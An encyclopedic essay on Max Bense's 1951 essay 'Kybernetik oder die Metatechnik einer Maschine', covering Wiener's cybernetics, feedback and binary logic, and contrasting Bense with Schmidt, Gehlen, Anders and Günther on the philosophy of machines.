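# Max Bense's essay "Cybernetics, or the Metatechnics of a Machine" (1951)

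## How Bense came to write about cybernetics

"Kybernetik oder die Metatechnik einer Maschine" ("Cybernetics, or the Metatechnics of a Machine") is an essay that the German philosopher Max Bense (1910–1990) published in 1951. It was an early West German response to *Cybernetics* (1948), in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed a single science of control and communication for animals and machines. Bense was concerned with *Technik*, the German word for technology as a whole, including its methods as well as its devices, which English-speaking scholars usually translate as "technics". Metatechnics was his term for the technics of the new cybernetic machines. He thought this technics blurs the line between material and non-material things. The account of the essay's content below relies on passages that scholars quote or paraphrase, chiefly Leopold (2022), in *On the relationships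 between philosophy of technology, cybernetics, and aesthetics*, and Hartmann (2010), in *»Unter die Haut der Welt«*.

### From physics to a chair in Stuttgart

Bense studied mathematics, physics, geology and philosophy, and took his doctorate at Bonn in 1937 with a dissertation on quantum mechanics. Günter Pritschow, rector of the University of Stuttgart, where Bense later taught, describes the next years in the university's memorial volume *Zum Gedenken an Max Bense* (2000). Bense refused to spend half a year at a Nazi training college, which he needed to do to qualify as a university lecturer. He went to work as a physicist for the chemical company I.G. Farben, then became a soldier and trained as a meteorologist. From 1942 until the end of the war he was a physicist and mathematician at an institute for electromedicine, so he had laboratory experience that few German philosophers of his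 generation shared.

After the war Bense became mayor of the small town of Georgenthal and then chief administrator of the University of Jena, in the Soviet occupation zone, where he could at last lecture. He left for the west with no post waiting for him on the last day of the 1948 summer term, having just attacked the theses of the Soviet philosopher Alexandrov in a lecture open to all faculties. From the summer of 1949 he taught philosophy and theory of science as a visiting professor at the technical university in Stuttgart, which made him an associate professor in the winter of 1950–51.

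Tübingen had also been a possibility. Horst Thomé, a literary scholar who spoke at the same memorial event, says Bense thought the heavily traditional humanities there would hinder his "philosophy of technical existence", while a school dominated by engineers and scientists offered a chance to rebuild the humanities on a technical basis.

### "Technische Existenz"

That philosophy takes its name from "Technische Existenz" ("Technical Existence"), the title essay of a book Bense published in Stuttgart in 1949. It starts from the claim that people now live in a technical world. In lines that Hartmann quotes, Bense calls this world irrefutable reality, not a mere possibility or a draft on paper that one could postpone. He writes that people inhabit "a net of visible and invisible functions and relations" (in Leopold's translation), made of metals and artificial stone, although they suppose that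 they live among gardens and houses on gentle slopes. They have given this net names such as village, city and state.

Christoph Hubig, a philosopher of technology who took up Bense's field at Stuttgart, explains in the Universität Stuttgart volume that Bense thought of technics as an irreversible process of denaturing. People could not remove the machinery and find an original human being underneath, as some philosophers of the time hoped to. Stewart, in *The Higher Forms Are Also the Weaker Ones*, an introduction to the English translation, puts the thesis more strongly: technics is a condition, already set by history, that shapes what human beings are as thinking creatures.

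Bense concluded from this that the task was to make the technical world habitable, since much of it may be unfit to live in, whereas a cultural pessimist might conclude that all is lost. Hubig reports that Bense thought merely proclaiming this task was a comfortless wish. It required a demanding theory that traces how structures of thought turn into the artificial structures people live among. *Max Bense* (Gunzenhäuser, 1990), a tribute by a computer scientist who had been Bense's student, explains why. In the technical world, theory takes over the supporting role that ceremony and convention once had, so if the theory decayed, the technical world would decay with it. The idea seems to be that a world built from calculations can only be kept going, and can only feel like home, if enough people understand the calculations.

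Bense wrote that his contemporaries had produced a technical world without being able to master it intellectually, and that because they had no theory of it, they also lacked clear ethical judgments about it. Part of his remedy, as Gunzenhäuser describes it, was schooling that would train specialists to fill their place in the technical world and also keep alive the ability to produce new ideas of every kind, including religious and aesthetic ones. Bense also wanted to add a second table to the table of moral rules that restrain action. It would restrain the technical ideas that people carry out, because he saw the self-destruction of the technical world as a real possibility.

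The essay calls for a theory of the technical world but does not supply one. Hubig, a sympathetic reader, says that such a theory is still missing. This may help explain why Wiener's book impressed Bense so much. According to Leopold, he came to regard it as the fundamental book of a modern philosophy of nature and technics.

### What Wiener had proposed

*Cybernetics* grew out of a wartime problem. Aircraft had become so fast that a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived, and Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to build a device that would predict that position. The pilot and usually the gunner were human, so, as Wiener tells it, the designers had to know these people's characteristics and build them into the system mathematically. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that an extremely important factor in voluntary action was what control engineers already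 called feedback.

Feedback means returning a system's output to its input so the system can correct its own behaviour. The household thermostat is Wiener's plainest example. Suppose someone sets it to 20 degrees and the room is at 18.

1. The thermostat registers the actual temperature and compares it with the setting. The room is two degrees too cold.
2. This difference switches a mechanism that opens the damper or lets more fuel into the furnace.
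3. The room warms up, and the new temperature acts on the thermostat in its turn. The difference is now smaller.
4. Once the room passes 20 degrees the difference changes sign, and the mechanism cuts the fuel.
5. The room cools below 20 degrees, and the cycle starts again.

The heating changes the temperature, which in turn changes the heating, so nobody has to stand by the furnace. Engineers call this kind of feedback negative because it opposes any departure from the setting.

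Wiener notes that a badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house swing violently. If the furnace keeps giving off heat long after the fuel stops, for example, the room may reach 23 degrees before it begins to cool, then drop to 17 before the furnace warms it again.

A little algebra, which Wiener gives in a more general form, covers both cases. Let X be the setting, and let a motor multiply whatever input Y it receives by a factor A, so that its output is AY. Now feed a share λ of that output back and subtract it from the setting. The motor receives Y = X − λAY, and solving for the output gives

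AY = AX / (1 + λA).

If λ = 1 and A is 10, the output is about 0.91X. Doubling the strength of the motor, so that A is 20, raises the output only to about 0.95X. This is why a ship's steering engine with feedback performs much the same under a heavy load as under a light one. But if λA reaches −1, the denominator is zero and the output grows without limit. This can happen even when the motor multiplies by a positive number, because in real devices A stands for an operation that includes delays, and a correction that arrives late enough pushes in the wrong direction.

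A message travels round such a loop. Wiener describes a railway signalman who pulls a lever to set a switch. The switch may be frozen, so the signalman must not assume that it has moved. An indicator in the signal tower shows him the switch's actual position, and he acts on that information. In the mathematical part of the book, Wiener treats messages statistically, as series of values that change over time and arrive mixed with noise, and calculates how much information gets through. It makes little difference to this approach whether a nerve or a wire carries the message.

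Animals also rely on feedback to control movement. A person picking up a pencil wills the result without consciously directing each muscle, and the nervous system receives continuous signals, mostly from the muscles and joints, about how far the hand still has to go. Wiener describes a patient who lacks this feedback because syphilis has damaged the part of the spinal cord that receives it. The muscles are sound, but without usable signals from the legs, the patient cannot stand with eyes covered. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether the opposite fault also occurred, in which a patient reaching for something overshoots, swings back too far, and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. There is such a disorder, called purpose tremor, and it often accompanies injury to the cerebellum.

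Wiener took this as a significant confirmation, and it is an impressive result for an engineering theory. But it is only one case, and it shows that the same description fits a patient and a faulty thermostat, not that the two are built alike. The three men had been careful on this point in a joint paper of 1943. von Herrmann, in *Einführung*, stresses that the paper did not assume that organisms and machines share an essence. It proposed a way of observing both, by relating what goes into an object to what comes out. Wiener later formed the name "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman. MIT Libraries' *Year 88* (2011), a short notice of the book, quotes the sentence that introduced the name, which applies it to the whole theory of control and communication, "whether in the machine or in the animal".

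The book also discussed computers. In 1940 Wiener had sent the engineer Vannevar Bush a list of recommendations for a fast calculating machine. The machine should be digital and preferably binary, use electronic tubes for switching, store its data, and run from start to finish without human intervention. Wiener thought that the machines built since then embodied all of these recommendations, but he did not claim to be their only source, because, he wrote, the ideas were in the spirit of the time.

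### The letter to *Merkur*

Bense's first known approach to a publisher about the essay was a 1949 letter to Hans Paeschke, editor of the West German cultural journal *Merkur*, trying to persuade him to print it. In the letter, which Hartmann quotes, Bense wrote that Paeschke would naturally be most interested in "the Eniac". He described it as occupying a room with sides of 150 metres, weighing 30 tonnes, using 150 kilowatts, and containing 15,000 radio tubes and 320 kilometres of wire. He added that the newest machines work on a yes-no principle, a point the essay would build on.

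The University of Pennsylvania completed ENIAC, the first fully electronic digital calculator, in 1946 to compute ballistic tables. Most of Bense's figures for it are about right. Standard descriptions give nearly 18,000 tubes, so his count is somewhat low. They agree with his 150 kilowatts and give the weight as 30 American tons, or about 27 tonnes. But he gives the room sides of 150 metres, whereas it measured roughly 30 by 50 feet. Fifty feet is about 15 metres, so the error may just be an extra zero. His length of wire is almost exactly 200 miles, which also suggests that Bense or his source converted figures from an American report.

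Stewart says that "Technische Existenz" precedes Bense's exposure to cybernetics, on which he first published two years later. The letter dates from the same year as "Technische Existenz", and without a month for each we can't tell which came first. The letter does show that by some point in 1949 Bense knew about electronic computers in fair detail and had written or was planning an essay on them. The lines that Hartmann quotes mention neither Wiener nor cybernetics, and they don't show whether Bense had read Wiener's book. He could have, since according to von Herrmann it had also come out in Paris in 1948 and was reviewed in *Le Monde* that December, but news of ENIAC could have reached a German physicist by other routes. Stewart's order of events may well be right. If so, the interval between "Technische Existenz" and Bense's first encounter with cybernetics could have been a matter of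 months.

The editors of *Merkur* were not easily persuaded, and Hartmann infers serious differences over terminology. Hartmann quotes Bense's impatient reply that one has to write densely nowadays, and that readers must accept a specialist's technical words as they stand. Bense complained that people expect readers to put up with anything in philology and the history of ideas, but not in technical matters. He had a point, but the editors' difficulty was real. German did not yet have a word for the computer, and in English a "computer" had until recently been a person employed to do sums. In *Diskursive Unruhe*, a study of Bense's post-war years, Bonitz (2024) follows his relations with the journal from his time as a contributor to an open break. It is unclear from Hartmann's account whether this quarrel contributed to the break.

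The essay appeared in 1951. The letter shows that Bense offered it to *Merkur*, but Hartmann does not say where it was first printed. It was republished in 1998, in the second volume of Bense's selected writings, and in 2004.

Leopold and Hubig each place the phrase about the net of visible and invisible functions in "Technische Existenz". Hubig finds it on page 192 of the 1949 book, one page after the sentence about irrefutable reality that Hartmann takes from the same book. A note in Hartmann instead assigns the phrase to the cybernetics essay, citing page 472 of the 1998 edition, but the essay ends on page 446, according to the page range in von Herrmann. Hartmann's next note cites the same page for the letter to Paeschke, which can hardly have been part of the essay, so page 472 probably belongs to an editor's commentary that quotes both.

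## Bense's argument about machines that calculate and regulate

Neither Leopold nor Hartmann follows the essay's argument from beginning to end. In its strongest form, the argument that emerges from the passages they quote or paraphrase runs roughly like this:

1. Technics has changed so much that it needs a philosophical study of its own.
2. The new machines turn principles of logic into principles of engineering.
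3. So they can perform functions that correspond to abilities of human consciousness, such as memory.
4. They do this in stretches of time too short for human action or thought.
5. Technics therefore reaches "under the skin of the world", where the line between material and non-material blurs, and people use it to make an environment that suits them as both natural and intellectual beings.

The order and the connecting words are a reconstruction, and Bense may have joined these claims differently.

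### A word modelled on metamathematics

Leopold explains that Bense modeled the word "metatechnics" on "metaphysics" and "metamathematics". The mathematician David Hilbert gave metamathematics its modern meaning in the 1920s. A metamathematician proves theorems about proofs rather than about numbers, for example that no proof from a given set of axioms can end in a contradiction. Bense thought that philosophers now needed to construct something similar for technics. He had already used the word in his 1950 book *Literaturmetaphysik*. Walther (1993), in *Die Entwicklung der Ästhetik im Werk von Max Bense*, quotes a sentence from the book in which theory has two concerns, the "metatechnics of machines" and the existential condition of whoever makes and uses them.

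The analogy with metamathematics holds only partly. Metamathematics is a study of mathematics, but in the passage that Leopold quotes, technics itself becomes metatechnics by entering zones it could not reach before. The word therefore covers both a new kind of technics and the philosophy of it. A charitable reading can connect the two senses, because metamathematics is itself mathematics. The logician Kurt Gödel gave every formula a number, so that statements about proofs became statements of arithmetic. A machine that carries out logic is somewhat similar, since engineers use logic to design machines and this machine does some of the logic. Neither Leopold nor Hartmann credits Bense with this idea, but it would explain why he wanted the prefix.

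Wiener did not use such a term, and he left the meaning of his own, "cybernetics", rather open. Müller (2008), in *Zur Geschichte der Kybernetik*, points out that *Cybernetics* contains no final definition of its subject. The first edition contains eight loosely connected essays, on topics as far apart as Newton's idea of time and psychopathology. This gave a philosopher looking for a new philosophy of technics in the book much freedom to interpret it.

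### From true and false to on and off

In the 1949 letter to Paeschke, Bense traced the yes-no principle of the latest electronic machines to propositional logic, which deals with statements that are either true or false and with their combinations. He credited this logic to Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, and to Bertrand Russell. He concluded that engineers had converted logical principles into technical ones. Hartmann takes these lines from the letter, but Leopold reports the same thought from the essay in very similar words, so it's fairly safe to count it as part of the essay's argument.

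A half adder shows what such a conversion involves. (The example is not Bense's.) It is a circuit that adds two binary digits. Let A be the statement "the first digit is 1" and B the statement "the second digit is 1", and let a switch be on when its statement is true. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false gives this table:

| A | B | Carry: A and B | Sum: A or B, but not both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
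| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two switches one after the other on a wire produce the carry column, since current flows only if both are on. The sum column works like a staircase light with a switch at each end. If the light is off when both switches are down, flipping either one up turns it on, and flipping both up leaves it off. The last row of the table gives a carry of 1 and a sum of 0, or 10, which is two in binary.

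To add longer numbers, an engineer joins two half adders in each column, so that the column can take in a carry from the one to its right. The whole circuit uses only "and", "or" and "not". For example, 3 + 1 is 11 + 01 in binary. The right-hand column gives 0 and carries 1. In the left-hand column, 1 + 0 gives 1, and adding the carried 1 gives 0 with another 1 to carry. The result is 100, or four.

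A machine needs more than the yes-no principle to do logic. An ordinary light switch has two positions and does no logic, so the wiring matters. So does how people read the switches, because a switch is neither true nor false in itself. If an engineer let "on" stand for "false", the two switches on one wire would compute "or" instead of "and", with no change to the hardware.

Bense's description only partly fits ENIAC, the machine he had just described to Paeschke. Each of ENIAC's circuits was either on or off, which matches the yes-no principle, but the machine represented numbers in decimal. For each decimal digit it had a ring of ten electronic circuits, only one of which was on at a time. To add 7, the machine sent seven pulses, which moved the "on" position seven places round the ring, and a step from nine to zero triggered a carry. Bense's sentence concerns "the latest" machines, however,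 and binary computers had been running at Manchester since 1948 and at Cambridge since May 1949. If he meant machines like these, he was right.

Leopold says that Bense traced attempts to mechanise mathematical thinking back at least to Blaise Pascal, who built an adding machine in the 1640s. Leibniz later built a machine that could also multiply. He described binary arithmetic, too, and hoped for a symbolic language in which people could settle disputes by calculating. Bense saw Wiener as continuing this work, and he could have found most of this history in Wiener's introduction. Wiener calls Leibniz the patron saint of cybernetics, notes that he and Pascal were both interested in building calculating machines, and thinks it unsurprising that the impulse behind mathematical logic also led to the mechanisation of thought.

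Wiener's account also draws on the nervous system. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts argued, as Müller describes it, that activity in a network of nerve cells is logically equivalent to calculation with operators such as "and" and "or". In their model a cell either fires or rests. A cell that fires only when two neighbours fire together acts as "and", while one that fires when either does acts as "or", so idealised nerve cells could in principle form a half adder. The sociologist Stichweh, in *Automaten*, a short study of Wiener's book, says that Wiener gave this hypothesis great weight. Wiener also considered yes-no switching the easiest way to carry out a long chain of calculations with few errors.

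### Memory without a claim to consciousness

In a passage translated by Leopold, Bense writes that Wiener's machines have functions that "correspond to certain characteristic abilities of human consciousness, such as memory". This claim is about what the machines do, and does not imply that they are conscious or recall their past as a person does. Hartmann quotes a similarly limited phrase about the mechanical reproduction of "certain" intellectual actions. Bense remained cautious, though not entirely consistent, in his foreword to the 1955 German translation of a book by the French cyberneticist Louis Couffignal. In the lines that Gunzenhäuser quotes, he first says that people call the new machines "thinking machines" perhaps with some exaggeration, and later that they deserve the name with some justification.

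A calculating machine needs memory to store intermediate results. To multiply 23 by 14, it might first work out 4 × 23 = 92 and store the result while it works out 10 × 23 = 230, then add the two. According to Stichweh, Wiener required that the machine be able to write to this memory, read it and erase it quickly. One method Wiener describes is to keep a train of pulses travelling round a closed circuit until something clears it. He suspected that the brain holds on to the immediate past in a similar way.

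Wiener also wanted storage to alter parts that influence the system as it runs. Stichweh thinks this may be the most interesting point in the discussion, because it means that memory helps determine the system's next step rather than serving as an archive to consult on rare occasions.

Wiener solidly supports Bense's comparison, but he also states exactly where it stops holding. Operators can clear a machine between problems, while a brain never comes close to erasing its past, so Wiener compared the brain to a single run of a machine and not to the machine itself.

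### A thousand additions before a reaction

According to Hartmann, Bense also held that the tools and industrial machines of earlier technics work on objects in the world, whereas metatechnics enters the fine structure of processes, down to stretches of time that, in Bense's words, human action or thought cannot exploit.

ENIAC gives a sense of the scale. It took 200 microseconds (0.0002 seconds) to add two ten-digit numbers. A person asked to press a button when a light comes on takes about 0.2 seconds, and

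0.2 / 0.0002 = 1,000.

ENIAC could therefore complete a thousand additions before its operator reacted to a signal to start. This comparison understates ENIAC's advantage at arithmetic, since pressing a button is much easier for a person than adding ten-digit numbers. A person with a desk calculator needed about twenty hours to work out the path of a shell that stayed in the air for a minute. ENIAC needed about thirty seconds, so it could finish before the shell landed.

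Technics had worked in very short times long before the calculating machine. A radio receiver of the 1930s responded to waves that oscillated a million times a second, too fast for any listener to follow. The calculating machine was new in that it fitted a whole chain of logical steps, each depending on the result of the last, into a fraction of a second. Bense's point about time is good if he meant it together with his point about logic, but the phrase that Hartmann quotes is too short to show whether he did.

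Wiener cared about speed too. According to Stichweh, he thought electrical technique made artificial systems considerably faster than organic ones, while living systems achieved their results on a much smaller scale. He wanted no one to intervene during a calculation, partly for the sake of speed. If an operator had to press a button after every addition, ENIAC would slow down about a thousandfold. Bense presents this exclusion of people as a fact about the new technics, whereas Wiener also treated it as a rule of design.

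### What Bense made of regulation

Speed also matters for regulating machines, because a late correction can make a feedback loop oscillate. Wiener thought a very fast calculating machine would make an ideal central nervous system for automatic control. Thermometers or photoelectric cells could supply its input, and its output could drive motors. Such a machine controlling a furnace might read several thermometers, calculate how quickly a room was warming, and cut the fuel before the temperature passed the setting.

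There is little evidence of how Bense treated regulation. He writes of the cybernetic machines "of which Norbert Wiener speaks", and Wiener speaks of regulators. But the examples that Leopold and Hartmann take from Bense all come from calculation and communication, and neither scholar reports a discussion of thermostats, governors or control engineering. Leopold writes about design and aesthetics and Hartmann about media, so both had reason to pick out passages on logic and information, and their accounts are weak grounds for concluding that Bense neglected regulation.

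Regulation was central for Wiener. Müller notes that the word "governor" comes from the Latin counterpart of the Greek word for steersman, and that an 1868 article on governors by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell helped to inspire the name "cybernetics". Wiener's 1943 paper with Rosenblueth and Bigelow described goal-directed behaviour in terms of feedback. Pursuing a goal seems at least as characteristic of a mind as storing a number, so a machine that holds a course would have given Bense a second function, besides memory, to support his case.

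Bense came closer to such a case in *Automobile and Information* (1970), which describes a car that translates data from its driver into movement, until the two form "a perfect human-machine team". A driver who keeps correcting a car's course resembles Wiener's steersman. But the piece is playful and appeared nineteen years after the essay, so we can't infer from it what Bense thought about regulators in 1951.

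### "Under the skin of the world"

Bense wrote that the cybernetic expansion of modern technics means "its expansion under the skin of the world", in Leopold's translation. He must partly have meant the fine structures and short times just described. Hartmann adds that people could no longer perceive how the new machines worked. They could watch Vannevar Bush's older analogue calculators at work, but nobody can see the voltages that represent numbers in an electron tube. Bense lacked words for all this, so he compared metatechnics to a "finely nerved telephone exchange". The comparison is a good one because a telephone exchange depends on which lines are connected, and very little on the amount of power.

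Bense draws the same contrast explicitly in the 1955 foreword, where he says that classical technics generates energy and performs work, while the new machines make communication and information possible. He ranks the construction of these machines above the atomic bomb as the decisive technical event of the age.

The essay's last claim, at least in the order Leopold quotes, is that human beings use technics to create an "environment" appropriate to their double role as natural and mental beings. Engines serve people mainly as bodies that need warmth and transport, and machines that store and calculate might serve them as thinking beings too. Bense is more confident here than in "Technische Existenz", where he had allowed that much of the technical world might be unfit to live in. Perhaps he was describing what technics can achieve rather than what it had achieved, since Walther quotes him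 in 1952 as saying that the perfection of the technical world depends essentially on our reason and imagination. By 1969, in a line Hubig quotes in the Universität Stuttgart volume, he held that only worlds people have anticipated and programmed can be humanly habitable.

Wiener was much less sure that the new environment would suit people. He wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the new one was bound to devalue the human brain, at least in its simpler, more routine decisions. Once that revolution was complete, a person of average ability or less might have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. He concluded that society would have to rest on values other than buying and selling, and took his worries to trade union officials.

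Wiener also worried about war. He wrote that he and his colleagues could only hand their science over to the existing world, and "this is the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". Stichweh quotes this sentence and adds that Wiener recommended concentrating on physiology and psychology because they were remote from war and exploitation. In his preface to the 1961 second edition, Wiener wrote that the social dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon".

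The passages that Leopold and Hartmann quote from Bense's essay don't deal with unemployment or war, though he may have discussed them elsewhere in it. In the 1955 foreword, he predicted a general intellectual unease, because people regard mental work as a human privilege and, like Pascal, as the source of their dignity. This worry is about self-respect, while Wiener's was mostly about livelihoods and lives. Wiener's bears more directly on Bense's claim about the environment, because the same machines might suit a philosopher or an engineer very well and a bookkeeper very badly.

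### Does a shared function blur the line?

The argument is weakest where it infers from similar function that the line between material and non-material is blurred. One of Bense's two pieces of evidence for this, in the passage Leopold quotes, is that logicians, mathematicians and technicians constantly collaborated to create the machines. This proves little, since collaboration between theologians and masons did not make the stones of cathedrals any less material.

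Bense also draws a comparison with memory. He seems to reason that memory belongs to the non-material realm because it is an ability of consciousness, so technics enters that realm when a machine has a corresponding function. But a notebook also keeps what its owner would otherwise forget, and nobody thinks notebooks threaten the distinction between matter and mind. Bense has a fair reply, which is that a notebook needs a reader, whereas a number stored in a machine affects the next operation without one.

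The reply makes machine storage more like memory but doesn't settle what follows from the similarity. A materialist could say that memory was a material process all along. Someone who believes in a separate mind could say that the machine only stores things, and that remembering takes a conscious being. Both keep a sharp line, so the shared function does not by itself blur it.

Wiener's 1961 preface gives a technical reason for the same caution. In his example, an engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into a "black box", a device whose internal structure is unknown, and a "white box", whose structure is known. The white box adjusts itself until it performs the same operation as the black one, although Wiener says their internal structure may be "vastly different". The example shows that matching performance reveals little about internal structure, but since both boxes are electrical,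 it doesn't show that a mind differs from a machine.

To reach his conclusion, Bense also needs the premise that being a memory is only a matter of doing certain things, whatever the memory is made of. He had something like it by 1970, when he wrote in the essay on the car that consciousness is not a substance but a function, and credited the idea to William James. The premise makes the argument much stronger, because memory becomes a role that either nerve cells or circulating pulses can fill, and it makes little sense to ask whether the role itself is material. But no passage that Leopold or Hartmann quotes from the 1951 essay states the premise. Bense comes closest when he writes of the "so-called" material and non-material realms, as if he already distrusted the division.

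The half adder raises a separate difficulty. Its wiring is material, but it computes "and" only because someone takes "on" to mean "true". If the meaning always comes from people, technics has not absorbed anything non-material. Regulation may avoid this difficulty, because when a signal cuts the fuel to a furnace, its effect does not depend on how anyone reads it, though it is unclear whether that effect amounts to meaning.

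"Information is information, not matter or energy", Wiener wrote, and he thought that no materialism that denied this could survive. The same number can exist as holes in a card or as pulses in a circuit, though the two share neither a substance nor an amount of energy. The philosopher Gotthard Günther later built a logic around information as a third category. Wiener and Bense agreed that the old division between matter and mind fits the new machines badly, but Wiener's formula is more useful because it identifies what that division leaves out. "Blurred" could mean that the division has moved, that it never existed, or that some things lie on both sides of it, and the quoted passages do not show which Bense meant.

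## Other German views of cybernetic machines

The physicist Hermann Schmidt (1894–1968) started from regulation, which hardly appears in the passages that scholars quote from Bense's essay. In 1939 the Association of German Engineers (VDI) asked him to chair a new committee on control engineering, which uses feedback to hold a quantity at a set value. According to *Cyberneticists at War and Peace* (Ramage and Bissell, 2015), he had begun to see that control engineering was generic and also applied outside technology, and his committee worked with physiologists as well as electrical engineers. Towards the end of the war he received a chair in Berlin, probably the first full chair in control engineering.

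The philosophers Arnold Gehlen, Günther Anders and Gotthard Günther published accounts of modern machines in 1956 and 1957. Neither Schmidt nor any of these three replies to Bense in the passages discussed below.

### Schmidt and the aircraft that flies itself

Schmidt set out his programme in the VDI's journal in 1941, seven years before Wiener's *Cybernetics*. He argued that technical and non-technical feedback systems are closely related. In a passage translated in the quotation collection *On Cybernetics (1940-1949)* (2020), he says that all they have in common is "the analogy of signal flows and the dynamics of control", whatever their anatomy or construction. So a physiologist studying body temperature and an engineer designing a boiler could draw the same diagram. Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow proposed a very similar idea in 1943. Bissell (2017) calls Schmidt the major figure in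 a German "proto-cybernetics" that predated Wiener. Few people noticed his work while cybernetics spread after the war, and German writers partly rediscovered it only in the 1960s.

In a 1942 article that von Herrmann quotes, Schmidt ranks technical objects by how far they fulfil their purpose without help. A hammer exists to drive in nails, but the carpenter has to supply the strength, skill, attention and thought. An aircraft that steers and stabilises itself needs none of these from a pilot. Schmidt concludes that the human subject is no longer any part of the means of flying, and that the technical object is now complete. This conclusion concerns only means, since someone still decides where the aircraft should go, and his argument does not imply that the machine has aims of its own.

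Bense compared machines with abilities of consciousness, while Schmidt asked how much they left for a person to do. The two approaches can give different results for the same machine. A simple autopilot stores almost nothing, so Bense would find little in it to compare with memory, but it ranks near the top of Schmidt's scale.

Schmidt later turned the scale into a history. In the time of the tool, people supplied both the physical force and the mental effort. The power machine took over the force, and the automaton then made the mental effort unnecessary. Schmidt thought that technics reached its "methodical completion" with the automaton. He also thought that nobody had planned this development, and that any group of people in the same conditions would be driven to repeat it.

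### Gehlen's missing organs

These later ideas of Schmidt's appear at length in Gehlen's *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* ("The Soul in the Technical Age", 1957). Ramage and Bissell say that Gehlen influenced Schmidt. Liggieri (2023), in *Between Technology and "Humans"*, traces the book to lectures Gehlen gave at a VDI conference in 1953 on how technology was transforming human beings.

Gehlen starts from the biological weakness of human beings, who have few specialised organs and unreliable instincts. No natural environment suits them as they are, so they have to alter whatever they find. Technics helps them in three ways. It replaces organs they lack, as a weapon substitutes for claws. It strengthens organs they have, as a hammer strengthens the fist. It also relieves them of effort, as a cart saves its owner from dragging a load. An aircraft does all three, because it replaces the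 wings people lack, outperforms any bird, and spares its passengers the effort of walking.

Gehlen argues that technics has moved from replacing organs to replacing organic things in general. Metal and plastics replaced wood, and coal and oil replaced muscle, so production was no longer limited by what grows in a year. He explains this shift with the French philosopher Henri Bergson's idea that the intellect grasps lifeless matter much better than it grasps life.

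Usefulness is only part of Gehlen's explanation. He also thinks people feel a "resonance" with anything that runs in a regular cycle, such as the stars or an engine, because human action is itself a cycle. A person acts, perceives the result, corrects the movement and eventually performs it from habit. Gehlen had already described this "circle of action" in earlier work, and he quotes Schmidt and Wiener on feedback in support. The idea is attractive, but he overstates the evidence for it. He claims that none of the countless people who tried to build a perpetual-motion machine expected a practical benefit, when some of them wanted to drive mills.

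On automatic machines Gehlen is exact and cautious. A car changes what it does on commands from outside, which he calls steering. A hot-water tank with a thermostat changes what it does according to its own result, which is regulation. The body regulates blood pressure in the same way:

1. Pressure in the aorta rises, and nerves in its wall send signals to the base of the brain.
2. The brain lowers the tension in the walls of the outer blood vessels, which widen.
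3. More blood flows out of the aorta, so the pressure there falls.
4. The nerves signal less, the vessels tighten, and the pressure climbs again.

Gehlen says that the regulator and the body share a form but no substance. He rejects the conclusion that the regulator shows that life is mechanical, and points out that nobody has built a technical copy of cell division. He thinks it is too early for a philosophical evaluation of the kind Bense had attempted six years before, and probably too early to call cybernetics an independent science.

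### Anders and the device nobody chooses

Anders (1956), in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Human Beings"), denied that people control modern devices the way the owner of Gehlen's cart decides when to use it. He argued that a means comes after a goal that someone has freely set. Radio and television shape people's picture of the world before they set any goals, so he called such devices "prior decisions". He also argued that devices cannot be assessed one at a time, because each meets the needs of other devices and creates needs for more. Together they make up a world, which in his view is not a means.

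At a conference someone objected that people could always switch the television off. Anders replied that this changes very little, because people who do so still live among viewers, and organisers already arrange real events to suit broadcasting. He added that some devices are so closely connected to the rest of life that giving up one puts everything else at risk.

Anders also thought that people fall behind what they make. He called one result Promethean shame, the embarrassment of an imperfect creature in front of its perfect products. He describes another in his chapter on the atomic bomb, where he argues that human beings are "smaller than themselves" because they can build a weapon whose effects they can neither imagine nor feel. He did not think the gap was hopeless, and the same chapter discusses how people might train their moral imagination.

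Anders writes mainly about radio, television and the bomb, so he fits awkwardly into a comparison of views on cybernetic machines. In his introduction, he jokes that the "computing machine" (he uses the English words) is also ready to call him obsolete. But his claim about prior decisions is general, and it would apply to a calculating machine that an office cannot do without.

### Günther's third value

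*Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* ("The Consciousness of Machines"; Günther, 1957) expands a lecture that Günther gave in the winter of 1955–56, first at Hamburg and then to the cybernetics working group at the technical university in Stuttgart, where Bense taught. Günther's preface does not mention Bense, so the visit is not evidence of an exchange between them.

Günther wanted a "trans-classical" logic with more than the usual two values, positive and negative. Two values suit a simple picture in which a thinker faces a world of things and a statement either fits those things or doesn't. But thinkers also meet other thinkers. To me, you are both part of the world I observe and someone who observes it, so you don't fit well as either the thinker or one of the things. Günther held that formal logic has to represent this difference between "I" and "you".

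Cybernetics mattered to Günther because it brought the distinction between "I" and "you" into engineering. He pointed to a 1962 article in which Donald MacKay, a researcher in Britain, gave this distinction a precise technical counterpart. Günther reasoned that if engineers can specify such a counterpart, the distinction must also matter to formal logic.

Günther wrote in the preface to the 1963 edition that the opposition of mind and matter was about to disappear as a philosophical problem, because new questions had made it uninteresting even though nobody had solved it. Bense thought the new machines blurred the line between material and non-material things. Günther went further and expected cyberneticists to stop asking where the line ran. He thought it equally senseless to ask whether humans would still be superior to a machine with a fully reflective consciousness.

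### Where the new machines begin

Bense and Günther both saw a break in the history of machines. Günther's 1952 commentary for the German edition of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* discussed how the concept of a machine was changing, and he later reprinted it as an appendix called "The 'Second' Machine". Schmidt and Gehlen saw automatic machines as completing a development that began with the first tools. The two views are closer than they look, because a gradual development can still produce something new. Gehlen notes that this one moves inward, with technics taking over first the work of outer organs, then physical force, and finally the circle of action with its conscious checks.

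Self-regulation cannot by itself mark a break in the history of machines in the 1940s, because it developed alongside the power machine. From 1788, James Watt's steam engines had a governor, two spinning weights that rose as the engine sped up and so reduced the flow of steam. This kept the speed steady without an operator's attention.

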